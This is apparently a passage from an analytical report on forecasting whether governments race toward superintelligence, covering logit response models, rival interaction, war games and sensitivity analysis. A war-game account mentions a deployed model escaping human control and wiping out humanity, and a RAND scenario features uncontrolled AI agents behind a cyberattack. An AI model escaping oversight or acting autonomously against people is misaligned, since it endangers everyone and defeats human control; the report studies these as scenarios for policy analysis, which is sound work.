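On this curve, a government with no net incentive acts half the time. That is a poor starting point for rare behaviour such as an attack on a rival's AI sites. A base rate can replace the 50%. The simplest way to do this is with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

log-odds of acting = log-odds of the base rate + λN

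Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, provide a theoretical reason for a formula like this. They model a decision-maker who can study the payoffs before choosing, but only at a cost. The best strategy produces a generalised logit, which depends on both the true payoffs and prior beliefs. With two options it has the same form as the formula above, with the decision-maker's overall chance of acting as the base rate. The more information costs, the lower the sensitivity, so a government that finds AI hard to assess will stay closer to its usual behaviour. (A forecaster's base rate usually comes from other governments, so the match is only approximate.)

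Suppose governments have accelerated in 10% of comparable cases. The log-odds of the base rate are ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20. With a net incentive of N = 0.03 and a sensitivity of 20, the log-odds of acting are −2.20 + 0.60 = −1.60, a probability of about 17%. With a sensitivity of 100, they are −2.20 + 3.00 = +0.80, or about 69%. The table gives the results for other net incentives.

| Net incentive | λ = 0 | λ = 20 | λ = 100 |
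|---|---|---|---|
| −0.015 (running example, P = 5%) | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| +0.03 (running example, P = 50%) | 10% | 17% | 69% |
| +0.10 | 10% | 45% | over 99% |

The net incentive has to rise by about 0.035 to double the odds of action if the sensitivity is 20, but by only 0.007 if the sensitivity is 100.

The formula also assigns a nonzero chance to acts that the government should regard as mistakes. In the running example, an attack on a rival's AI sites had a net incentive of −0.05, and the base rate, taken from the record of attacks on states with nuclear weapons, was about 8%. The chance of attack is then 3% at a sensitivity of 20 and below 0.1% at a sensitivity of 100. That difference would matter a good deal to a rival planning its defences.

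The incentive may also change suddenly. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that the attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. Revolutions in the Arab world drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. A forecast that covers several years should allow for shocks like these.

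Suppose a government's net incentive is now −0.015, but there is a 30% chance of an event that raises it to +0.03. At a sensitivity of 100, the chance of action is 0.7 × 2.4% + 0.3 × 69%, or about 22%. Averaging the two incentives first gives a net incentive of −0.0015 and a chance of only 9%. The forecaster should average the chances rather than the incentives, because most of the risk comes from the less likely case.

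### Counting the incentive twice

Adding the whole net incentive to the base rate assumes that governments in the past cases had no net incentive on average. More exactly, it assumes that a government with a net incentive of zero would have acted at the base rate. If the past governments already had something to gain, their conduct reflects it, and only the difference should count:

log-odds of acting = log-odds of the base rate + λ(N − average N in the past cases)

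If the average in the past cases was also +0.03, the estimate stays at 10% whatever the sensitivity. If it was +0.02, a sensitivity of 100 gives 23% instead of 69%. If the past governments mostly faced a loss from acting, averaging −0.02, the correction raises the estimate from 69% to 94% at the same sensitivity.

The risk of double counting is greatest when the base rate comes from cases where governments had strong reasons to act. The permanent members of the UN Security Council, for instance, built nuclear weapons because they expected to gain a great deal from them. Adding the full value of superintelligence to their base rate of 86% would treat them as if they had been indifferent to getting those weapons.

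Adjusting an expert forecast for the racing incentive can also count that incentive twice. Some participants in the workshop on government-led AI projects had competition with China in mind, so the group's 34% forecast already partly reflects it. A forecaster should raise that figure only to the extent that the government's incentive has changed since the workshop or that the participants misjudged it.

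### When the rival responds too

McKelvey and Palfrey designed their theory for games, in which each player's incentive depends on what the others do. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds imperfectly to the others but correctly estimates how likely they are to take each action. As the errors in the players' responses shrink to zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

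In the running example at P = 50%, accelerating is worth +0.03 against a cautious rival and +0.08 against an accelerating one, if a second racer adds no risk. If the rival accelerates with probability r, the net incentive is 0.03 + 0.05r. Suppose both countries have a 10% base rate and the same sensitivity. The equilibrium r is the value at which each country's chance of accelerating equals the chance the other expects.

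| Sensitivity | Chance if the rival stays cautious | Chance for each country in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 20% |
| 60 | 40% | 91% |
| 100 | 69% | over 99% |

At low sensitivity, the rival's expected behaviour hardly affects a country's chance of racing. At a sensitivity of 60, a country that thinks its rival is fairly likely to race becomes more likely to race itself, which gives the rival more reason to do the same, and the chance of racing more than doubles. In *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, Signorino (1999) warns that ordinary logit models of conflict generally leave out this kind of interdependence.

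The equilibrium may exaggerate the effect because it assumes each government judges the other's chances correctly. *Strategic interaction and interstate crises* (2008) develops a version in which states have private information and learn about each other over time. This version is closer to how two secretive governments would behave, but it needs more inputs. If the base rate comes from past rivalries in which both sides reacted to each other, the 10% already includes some of the effect.

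### What could fix the sensitivity

No one seems to have published an estimate of the sensitivity for governments in an AI race. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to data from laboratory experiments, but a sensitivity measured on those payoffs can't be applied to a scale where 1 is the gap between first and second place in a race for superintelligence.

The closest evidence from real governments comes from Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*. They study crises in which one state threatens another state's ally. The attacker decides whether to attack, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight or give in. The chance that the defender fights is

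Φ((value of war − value of giving in) / (σ√2))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same S-shape as the logit curve. σ is the spread of the part of each state's values that outsiders can't observe. As σ increases, the choice goes from nearly certain to looking like a coin toss. The fitted model correctly predicts over 96% of the attackers' choices from facts such as the balance of forces, nuclear weapons, alliances and trade.

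This is good evidence that governments in a crisis respond to their circumstances in a regular way, but it doesn't give the sensitivity needed here. Multiplying the values and σ by ten leaves the formula's result unchanged, so we can estimate only their ratio from a record of choices. To express σ in the running example's unit, we would have to know how much a change in the balance of forces is worth compared with winning an AI race.

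The crises are also a selected group because, as Signorino and Tarar acknowledge, their data begin after a threat and a counterthreat. A state that threatens a country with a powerful protector is probably more willing than most to fight, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to that of a government still deciding whether to start a confrontation. A government considering whether to race is closer to that earlier stage.

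The sensitivity estimated from the nuclear record depends heavily on the missing unit. The estimated chance of building the bomb was 86% for permanent members of the Security Council and 33% for the nations in the CIA's prediction, a difference of about 2.5 in log-odds. Assuming net incentive alone explains this gap, the sensitivity is about 25 if the permanent members' net incentive was higher by 0.10, and about 100 if it was higher by 0.025. Nobody knows which is closer, and differences in industrial capacity could account for much of the gap.

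Forecasters can also easily mistake a good fit for evidence. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that without further assumptions the theory can fit any behaviour in any normal-form game, even under strong restrictions on the errors. The logit formula is more restrictive, but a forecaster who chooses a new sensitivity for every case after seeing the outcome has the same freedom. A real test would estimate the sensitivity from one set of cases and use it to predict another.

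### What Washington and Beijing have done

Recent policy offers a rougher check on whether racing incentives are driving governments. An act is evidence of a large racing incentive only if a government with a small one would have been less likely to do it. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of cutting AI regulation if its racing incentive is large and a 60% chance if it is small. If the two were equally likely beforehand, seeing the cut raises the probability of a large incentive from 50% to about 57%.

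The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 is not clear evidence of a large incentive, because a government that expected AI to be an ordinary, valuable industry could have done everything in it. In the foreword, President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to TIME, the plan promoted energy infrastructure, data centres and chip factories, and promised to remove "onerous regulation". It mentioned neither AGI nor the danger of losing control of superhuman systems.

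One of the plan's policies is evidence against a large incentive. It encouraged American companies to release open versions of their AI systems, so that the world would not come to depend on Chinese ones. This makes sense in a contest for market share and influence, but a government that expected the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep the most capable systems secret, since a rival can study and copy an open model. The government might have meant only less capable models, in which case the policy is weaker evidence.

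The plan also called for agencies to prioritise research on controlling AI and understanding how it works, because frontier systems are "poorly understood". This suggests that Washington did not want speed above all else. But a government with a large incentive to win could also want this research, because an army can't rely on a weapon it doesn't understand.

Domestic politics explains much of the rest. TIME describes how libertarian venture capitalists who resented Biden's AI policies gained influence over technology policy in the new administration. On inauguration day in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to some of OpenAI's best, apparently at a much lower cost. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, then told the White House that the American lead was narrowing and urged it to cut regulation. In February, Vice President JD Vance argued that restricting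 AI would unfairly help established companies and paralyse a promising technology.

Industry lobbying and a change of party could have produced the same deregulation without any expectation of superintelligence. A racing incentive may still have contributed, since lobbyists used the fear of China because officials took it seriously. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that China would win if the United States hobbled itself with unnecessary rules. But the companies had a commercial interest in fewer rules whether or not the fear was justified.

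The Super Intelligence Force of October 2026 is somewhat stronger evidence. Its name shows that superintelligence had become a subject of policy, and if the incentive to race were large, we would expect both Clayton's remark about not being first and his rejection of a pause. But a government can set up a task force without committing to much, and a president who just disliked regulation would also reject a pause. Several acts like these shouldn't count as independent evidence if the same few people decided on all of them for the same reasons.

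Evidence about China has a different weakness because much of it concerns companies. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a unilateral pause would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Large technology companies have commercial reasons to invest in AI, so neither this roadmap nor DeepSeek's model shows how much China's leaders would sacrifice to win the race.

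Acts that require sacrifice would be more informative, particularly those that make little sense unless coming first is valuable. Examples are a crash programme that spends far more on speed than ordinary economic returns could justify, and sudden secrecy at laboratories that used to publish their work. Sabotage would be even more informative.

### War games

War games let researchers observe how people respond to a race that hasn't happened. The TIME article describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. No team spent anything on safety research in the turn before human-level AI came within reach. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe,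 and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

The players chose to race, but the rules determined the consequences. The game's designers believe that very powerful AI is close and probably dangerous, and they built both beliefs into the rules. They admit the game is a flawed way to predict the future. Its moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, says he wants players to leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things can go wrong.

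A RAND exercise bears more directly on the response curve. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They next learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. They then had to recommend a course of action to the president.

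Participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Recommendations therefore varied with perceived g and c in the direction expected from the formula.

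The exercise doesn't show how strongly the recommendations varied with the beliefs, and the beliefs may not have caused the recommendations. Someone who already favours confrontation with China may be readier to believe in a first-mover advantage. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen teams different briefings about the value of first place. If 10% of teams with a net incentive of zero accelerated, and 30% of teams with a net incentive of +0.03 did, the implied sensitivity would be 45. Six runs are far too few for such an estimate, but RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations on advanced AI, so a large enough experiment seems feasible.

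RAND designed its exercises for preparedness, not prediction, according to Girven, who writes about them for RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same series, uses its exercises to propose capabilities such as better biological surveillance and early warning. In another RAND scenario, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible for a cyberattack about a week earlier in game time, and they must advise the president again.

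Players in these games advise a president but don't face voters, lose allies or live with the war they might start, so they may be bolder than a real leader. Or they may be more cautious, because they gain nothing from a success that would make a president famous. Most of the games begin with a crisis, so they leave out the quiet years when governments might never consider racing. Predd and colleagues also note that the more aggressive responses would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which is much easier to recommend than to do.

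Games with serving officials could come closer to real decisions. In 2022, Sullivan began a planning process for AGI in the White House Situation Room, with representatives of the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among other offices. They tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and played them against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan wouldn't tell TIME how the exercises ended.

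Some researchers now use AI systems as players in crisis games. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. Such games could be useful for measuring sensitivity because they are easier to repeat than games that need officials to play. But League and Dawson say that nobody yet knows what makes AI players escalate, so a sensitivity estimated from the AI players' choices might not apply to governments, even if it describes the AI systems well.

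## Which assumptions change the answer

Every input in the running example is a guess. Sensitivity analysis shows how much each guess matters by changing the inputs and recalculating the result. Because a leader may value a win less if it comes under a successor, the full formula is

net incentive = P(g × w − c) − k

where w = q + (1 − q)s. We start from P = 0.5, q = 0.5, s = 0.2, g = 0.20, c = 0.10 and k = 0.02. These values make w = 0.6, so the net incentive is 0.5 × (0.12 − 0.10) − 0.02 = −0.01. The basic formula gave +0.03 because it counted a successor's win in full.

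### One input at a time

The table changes each input in turn and holds the others at their starting values.

| Input | Start | Range | Net incentive across the range | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, arrival probability | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.018 to −0.002 | 1 |
| q, in-office share | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.042 to +0.022 | 0.625 |
| g, racing gain | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.35 | −0.055 to +0.035 | 0.233 |
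| c, added risk cost | 0.10 | 0 to 0.30 | +0.04 to −0.11 | 0.08 |
| s, after-office weight | 0.2 | 0 to 1 | −0.02 to +0.03 | 0.4 |
| k, ordinary cost | 0.02 | 0 to 0.05 | +0.01 to −0.04 | 0.01 |

The added risk cost changes the result most, and the arrival probability, P, changes it least. P multiplies a bracket worth only 0.02, so even if superintelligence were certain to arrive, the government's gain of 0.02 would only cancel out the ordinary cost. Raising q can change the sign of the result because it makes the bracket larger, which raising P doesn't do.

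P would matter more with other starting values. If q is 0.7, the bracketed term rises to 0.052 and accelerating is worthwhile once P exceeds about 38%. If q is 0.3, the term is negative, so accelerating becomes worse as arrival becomes more likely.

The effect of q also depends on the other inputs. A leader who is sure to be in office still needs P to exceed the basic formula's 20%, and q has no effect if the leader values a successor's win as much as their own.

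### Choosing the ranges

An input looks more important when it is tested over a wider range. GAO's *Sensitivity Analysis in Cost Estimating*, guidance from the US federal government's auditors, avoids this problem by measuring how far an input must move before a different option becomes the best one. It calls an input sensitive if a change of 10–50% is enough, and very sensitive if less than 10% is enough. In the running example, g, c and q are sensitive, because the best option changes if g rises by 17%, c falls by 20% or q rises by 25%. The ordinary cost is on the borderline at 50%, and P and s would both have to double.

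But s would only have to rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and few outsiders could estimate a leader's feelings about a successor that precisely. A percentage test varies a well-measured input and a wild guess by the same proportion. GAO's *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis* rejects tests that only move each input up and down by a subjective percentage, and calls for analysts to document where the variation comes from. A forecaster could base the range for q on the spread of published timelines and the range for s on the list of likely successors.

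It also matters what the analyst holds fixed. A result may stay the same when one input changes only because the modeller changed another input too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies racing through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his baseline, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. When he lengthens the period to 36 months and changes nothing else, the companies slow down and the chance of catastrophe falls to 66%. It stays at 75% if he also adjusts how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning the prize, so that the companies still put half their computing power into research.

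Testing only the two ends of an input's range is safe in the net-incentive formula, because each input pushes the result steadily in one direction. In more complicated models, the worst outcome can lie between the two ends, where this test would miss it. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft thesis, finds that people's chance of survival is lowest when AI is moderately dangerous. If AI is very safe, people use a lot of it and usually survive, and if it is very dangerous, they hardly use it.

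### Several inputs at once

The net incentive is about +0.3 with the most favourable values in the table and about −0.3 with the least favourable. P is 0.9 in both cases because a higher P magnifies whatever gain or loss the other inputs produce. Changing P hardly affects the result at the starting point.

If every combination of the inputs is a point in a box, changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the box. Saltelli (2016) notes that with ten inputs, this leaves 99.75% of the combinations unexplored. With the six inputs here, it leaves about 92% unexplored.

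One remedy is to map two inputs against each other, as Roussel and colleagues do with the size of the lead and the severity of a catastrophe, which can show how changes offset each other. In Aarne and Petrie's treaty model, raising the value of a win from 1.5 to 2 times the value of cooperation lowers the chance of winning at which a state would cheat from 74% to 56%. The risk of catastrophe in a race would have to rise from 10% to roughly a third to bring that threshold back to about 74%. If a win is still worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, cutting the risk from 10% to 5% lowers the threshold only from 74% to 70%. Two analysts who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about the treaty because they value a win differently.

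Interactions also make it hard to tell which input is responsible for a result. In Gan's baseline, a rule that set the same pace for every company would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. He attributes the difference to two causes, the contest for the prize and each company's counting only its own share of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it second closes only 39%. The contest's average share is therefore 65%, which makes it the larger cause. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that share falls to 44% and the contest becomes the smaller cause.

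### Monte Carlo simulation

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the result is. The usual tool for uncertainty analysis is Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst decides how likely each value of each input is, and a computer then draws one value for every input at random, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting distribution shows the average net incentive and how often it is positive.

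A distribution can lead to a very different conclusion from a product of best guesses, as *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows for a question in astronomy. The paradox is that we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Estimates of how many civilisations there should be often come from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of habitable planets on which life begins.

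The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" has nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints gives each star a one in a billion chance of producing intelligent life. At those odds, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain 100 civilisations on average and would almost certainly not be empty. But when a computer draws the nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

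Because the factors are independent, both calculations give an average of 100 civilisations, but the best guesses gave a very wrong chance of an empty galaxy. Using ranges based on their reading of the science, Sandberg and colleagues find an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance that we are alone in it. Lumina rebuilt the model and found a 48% chance that we are alone.

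A simulation still depends on judgement. Much of the result in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* comes from one factor, the rate at which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues give this rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Someone who thought the rate was better understood would get a different answer from the same method.

A small version of the running example can be worked out by hand. Suppose P and q are each 0.1 or 0.9, g is 0.05 or 0.35, and c is 0 or 0.20, while s and k stay fixed. This gives 16 equally likely combinations. The results average −0.01, as before, but range from −0.19 to +0.27. Five of the 16 are positive, so accelerating has a 31% chance of being worthwhile.

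A government that has to choose now should use the average net incentive across the 16 cases. An outsider forecasting its choice should instead work out the chance of action in each case and average those chances, as with sudden shocks. With a base rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 100, the chance of acceleration is 4% at the average net incentive, but the average of the chances in the 16 cases is about 25%.

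### When inputs move together

The 16 cases treat the inputs as independent, which they probably aren't. A sudden leap that raised g would probably also raise c, as Katzke and Futerman's argument implies, and could bring superintelligence sooner.

Cost estimators have a similar problem, since one cause can make many parts of a project expensive at once. GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* says that analysts should never ignore this correlation, because doing so makes the total look more certain than it is. The National Academy of Construction's *An Overview of Correlation* says that correlation changes the spread of the total but not the expected costs. Neither rule applies directly to the net incentive, because calculating it involves subtracting and multiplying inputs as well as adding them.

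The first case is subtraction, with P and q fixed at 0.5. If g and c are independent, the four possible results are −0.105, −0.015, −0.005 and +0.085. If a sudden leap in AI raises g and c together, only −0.015 and −0.005 remain. The average is −0.01 either way, but the correlation makes the answer more certain here by reducing the chance that accelerating is worthwhile from 25% to zero.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, correlations between them can also change the average. The next table uses the same values as the 16 cases, with superintelligence equally likely to arrive quickly or slowly. The listed inputs all take their high values if it arrives quickly and their low values if it arrives slowly. Any inputs not listed stay independent.

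| Inputs that are high if arrival is fast | Average net incentive |
|---|---|
| None (all four independent) | −0.010 |
| P and c | −0.050 |
| P, q, g and c | +0.036 |
| P, q and g | +0.076 |

Each input has the same range and average in every row, so an analyst who checked the inputs one by one couldn't tell the rows apart. The last row shows the result if a government accounts for a fast arrival making first place more valuable but not for it also being more dangerous. Including the danger halves the net incentive. The linked rows assume perfect links. Real ones would be weaker, so the true average probably lies between the independent case and the linked ones.

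Gan's model gives one reason to expect g and c to be linked. Suppose the advantage of a head start stays the same, as does the 75% chance of catastrophe when companies put half their computing power into research. With a 12-month takeoff the companies race as hard as the model allows and the chance of catastrophe is 79%, compared with 66% for a 36-month takeoff. The shorter period is more dangerous because it makes the companies race harder. (At nine months the chance is 77%, so the link isn't perfectly regular.)

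Six inputs have 15 pairwise correlations, which nobody can estimate for an event that has never happened. GAO describes an easier method, in which the analyst identifies a shared cause and sets all the inputs it affects to match. For an AI race, that means describing a fast and a slow arrival of advanced AI, choosing a full set of inputs for each, and averaging the two results.

### Long chains of cautious guesses

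An analyst can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Suppose a usable advantage requires ten things to go right, and each has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones happened. The chance that all ten happen is 35%. An analyst who cautiously writes 80% for each step gets 11%, which is too low by a factor of three even though each guess looks reasonable.

Ignoring a shared cause understated the chance that a lead would be both decisive and lasting, and the error is larger in a longer chain. Suppose each of the ten steps has a 95% chance if AI progress is explosive and a 65% chance if it is gradual, with both cases equally likely. The average chance for each step is 80%, and multiplying these averages again gives 11% for the whole chain. The correct figure is 31%, nearly all of it from the explosive case.

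The answer will also be too small if the analyst enters a typical value where the formula needs an average. In Sandberg and colleagues' example with nine factors, more than half the draws give a product below a tenth of the average, because a few high draws pull the average up. The answer may also be too small because the chain covers only one route to an advantage, such as building robot factories, when cyberattacks could bring the same advantage.

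Long chains can still be useful. A plan that needs ten things to go right usually fails, and writing out the steps can reveal one that nobody had considered. A sensible check is to estimate the whole outcome directly, for instance from a base rate, and compare the two results. If the steps give 11% and the direct estimate is 30%, the analyst should find out why before using either.

Both sides of the formula need the same treatment. Loss of control also requires several things to go wrong, so an analyst could shrink c in the same way. If c comes from a ten-step chain and the analyst gives each step a probability of 80% instead of 90%, c falls from 0.10 to about 0.03. The net incentive then rises from −0.01 to +0.025, and the government accelerates because its analyst's caution about assigning high probabilities lowered the estimated risk of losing control.

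### Tiny probabilities of enormous prizes

The opposite error is to let one extreme possibility determine the answer. An adviser might see a one-in-a-million chance that the winner will control resources worth a billion times the ordinary prize. This raises the expected gap between first and second place from 1 to 1,001. The racing gain then rises from 0.20 to about 200, and no plausible value of q or k changes the answer.

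The same possibility also makes catastrophe worse, because a catastrophe would destroy the enormous prize. In the running example, accelerating raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70% but adds a 5% risk of catastrophe. The chance of winning safely therefore rises from 50% to 66.5%. If only the winner enjoys the enormous prize, accelerating still looks overwhelmingly attractive. If everyone shares it, accelerating looks terrible, because it lowers the chance that anybody survives to use the prize by five points. The adviser's answer therefore depends almost entirely on who would share the prize, even though the prize will probably never exist.

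Discounting such cases by ignoring every probability below some limit causes problems. A government that ignored risks below one in 100,000 would dismiss a daily one-in-a-million risk, which adds up to about one in 270 over ten years. Most people would also accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize. Repeating that trade enough times leaves them with a tiny chance of an enormous prize, and anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which of the small steps was a mistake.

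On the other side, nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance without comparable cases, and the difference changes the result a thousandfold. The chance that the adviser's reasoning contains an error is also far higher than one in a million. Claims of a larger prize should get smaller probabilities, since otherwise anyone could win an argument by naming a bigger prize. There may also be an equally small chance that racing ruins an equally large prize in some way nobody has thought of.

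The value of the prize may also grow more slowly than its size. If each doubling of resources adds the same value, a billion times the resources is only about 30 doublings, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth almost nothing. Currie's model has this feature. He suggests that accepting an added 3% risk of extinction might make sense for someone whose income would double from $1,000 a year, but not for someone who already has $100,000.

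These seem good reasons not to let such a case settle a decision, but they don't justify setting every small probability to zero. An analyst can calculate the result with and without the extreme case and report both. Forecasting a government's behaviour is easier, because only the possibilities its officials take seriously can affect what it does. A government can't dismiss the extra 5% risk of catastrophe in the running example as a tiny probability, since people routinely insure against much smaller risks.

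### Choosing the next number to research

GAO's *Conduct Risk And Uncertainty Analysis* advises managers to spend resources learning more about the inputs that affect the result most. A more exact test is the value of information, which is how much better a government can expect to do if it learns an input before deciding. Learning an input has value only if it might change the decision.

At the starting values the government doesn't accelerate, so its net gain is 0. If it learns that c is 0, which has probability 0.5 across the 16 cases, it accelerates and expects to gain 0.04. If it learns that c is 0.20, it still doesn't accelerate. Learning c is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, which equals the ordinary cost of accelerating. The table gives the same calculation for each input.

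| Input | Possible values | Net incentive after the more favourable finding | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 or 0.20 | +0.04 | 0.020 |
| g | 0.05 or 0.35 | +0.035 | 0.018 |
| q | 0.1 or 0.9 | +0.022 | 0.011 |
| s | 0 (80% likely) or 1 (20% likely) | +0.03 | 0.006 |
| k | 0 or 0.04 | +0.01 | 0.005 |
| P | 0.1 or 0.9 | −0.002 | 0 |

Another forecast of P, the probability that superintelligence arrives in the period, would be worthless to this government by itself, because no result would lead it to accelerate. If the government will also learn q, learning P adds about 0.003. The ranking also depends on the starting point. A leader who counts a successor's win in full starts at +0.03 and would accelerate without further research. Learning P is worth 0.005 to that leader, because P might turn out to be only 10%.

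The choice of which input to study next depends on how hard each one is to learn, as well as how valuable it is to know. A leader's own staff can estimate s by asking the leader, while an outside forecaster may never learn it. Estimating c requires difficult research on whether developers can control advanced AI, and the answer will be imperfect. A perfect study of c would be worth 0.02, but one that is right 75% of the time would be worth only 0.0075. A study that is right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even its more favourable finding would leave the net incentive at zero.

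Research also takes time. If the rival pulls ahead during a year's delay, so that g falls from 0.20 to 0.12, learning c perfectly a year from now is worth 0.008, even if q stays the same. A study that is available today and right 75% of the time is worth almost as much, 0.0075.
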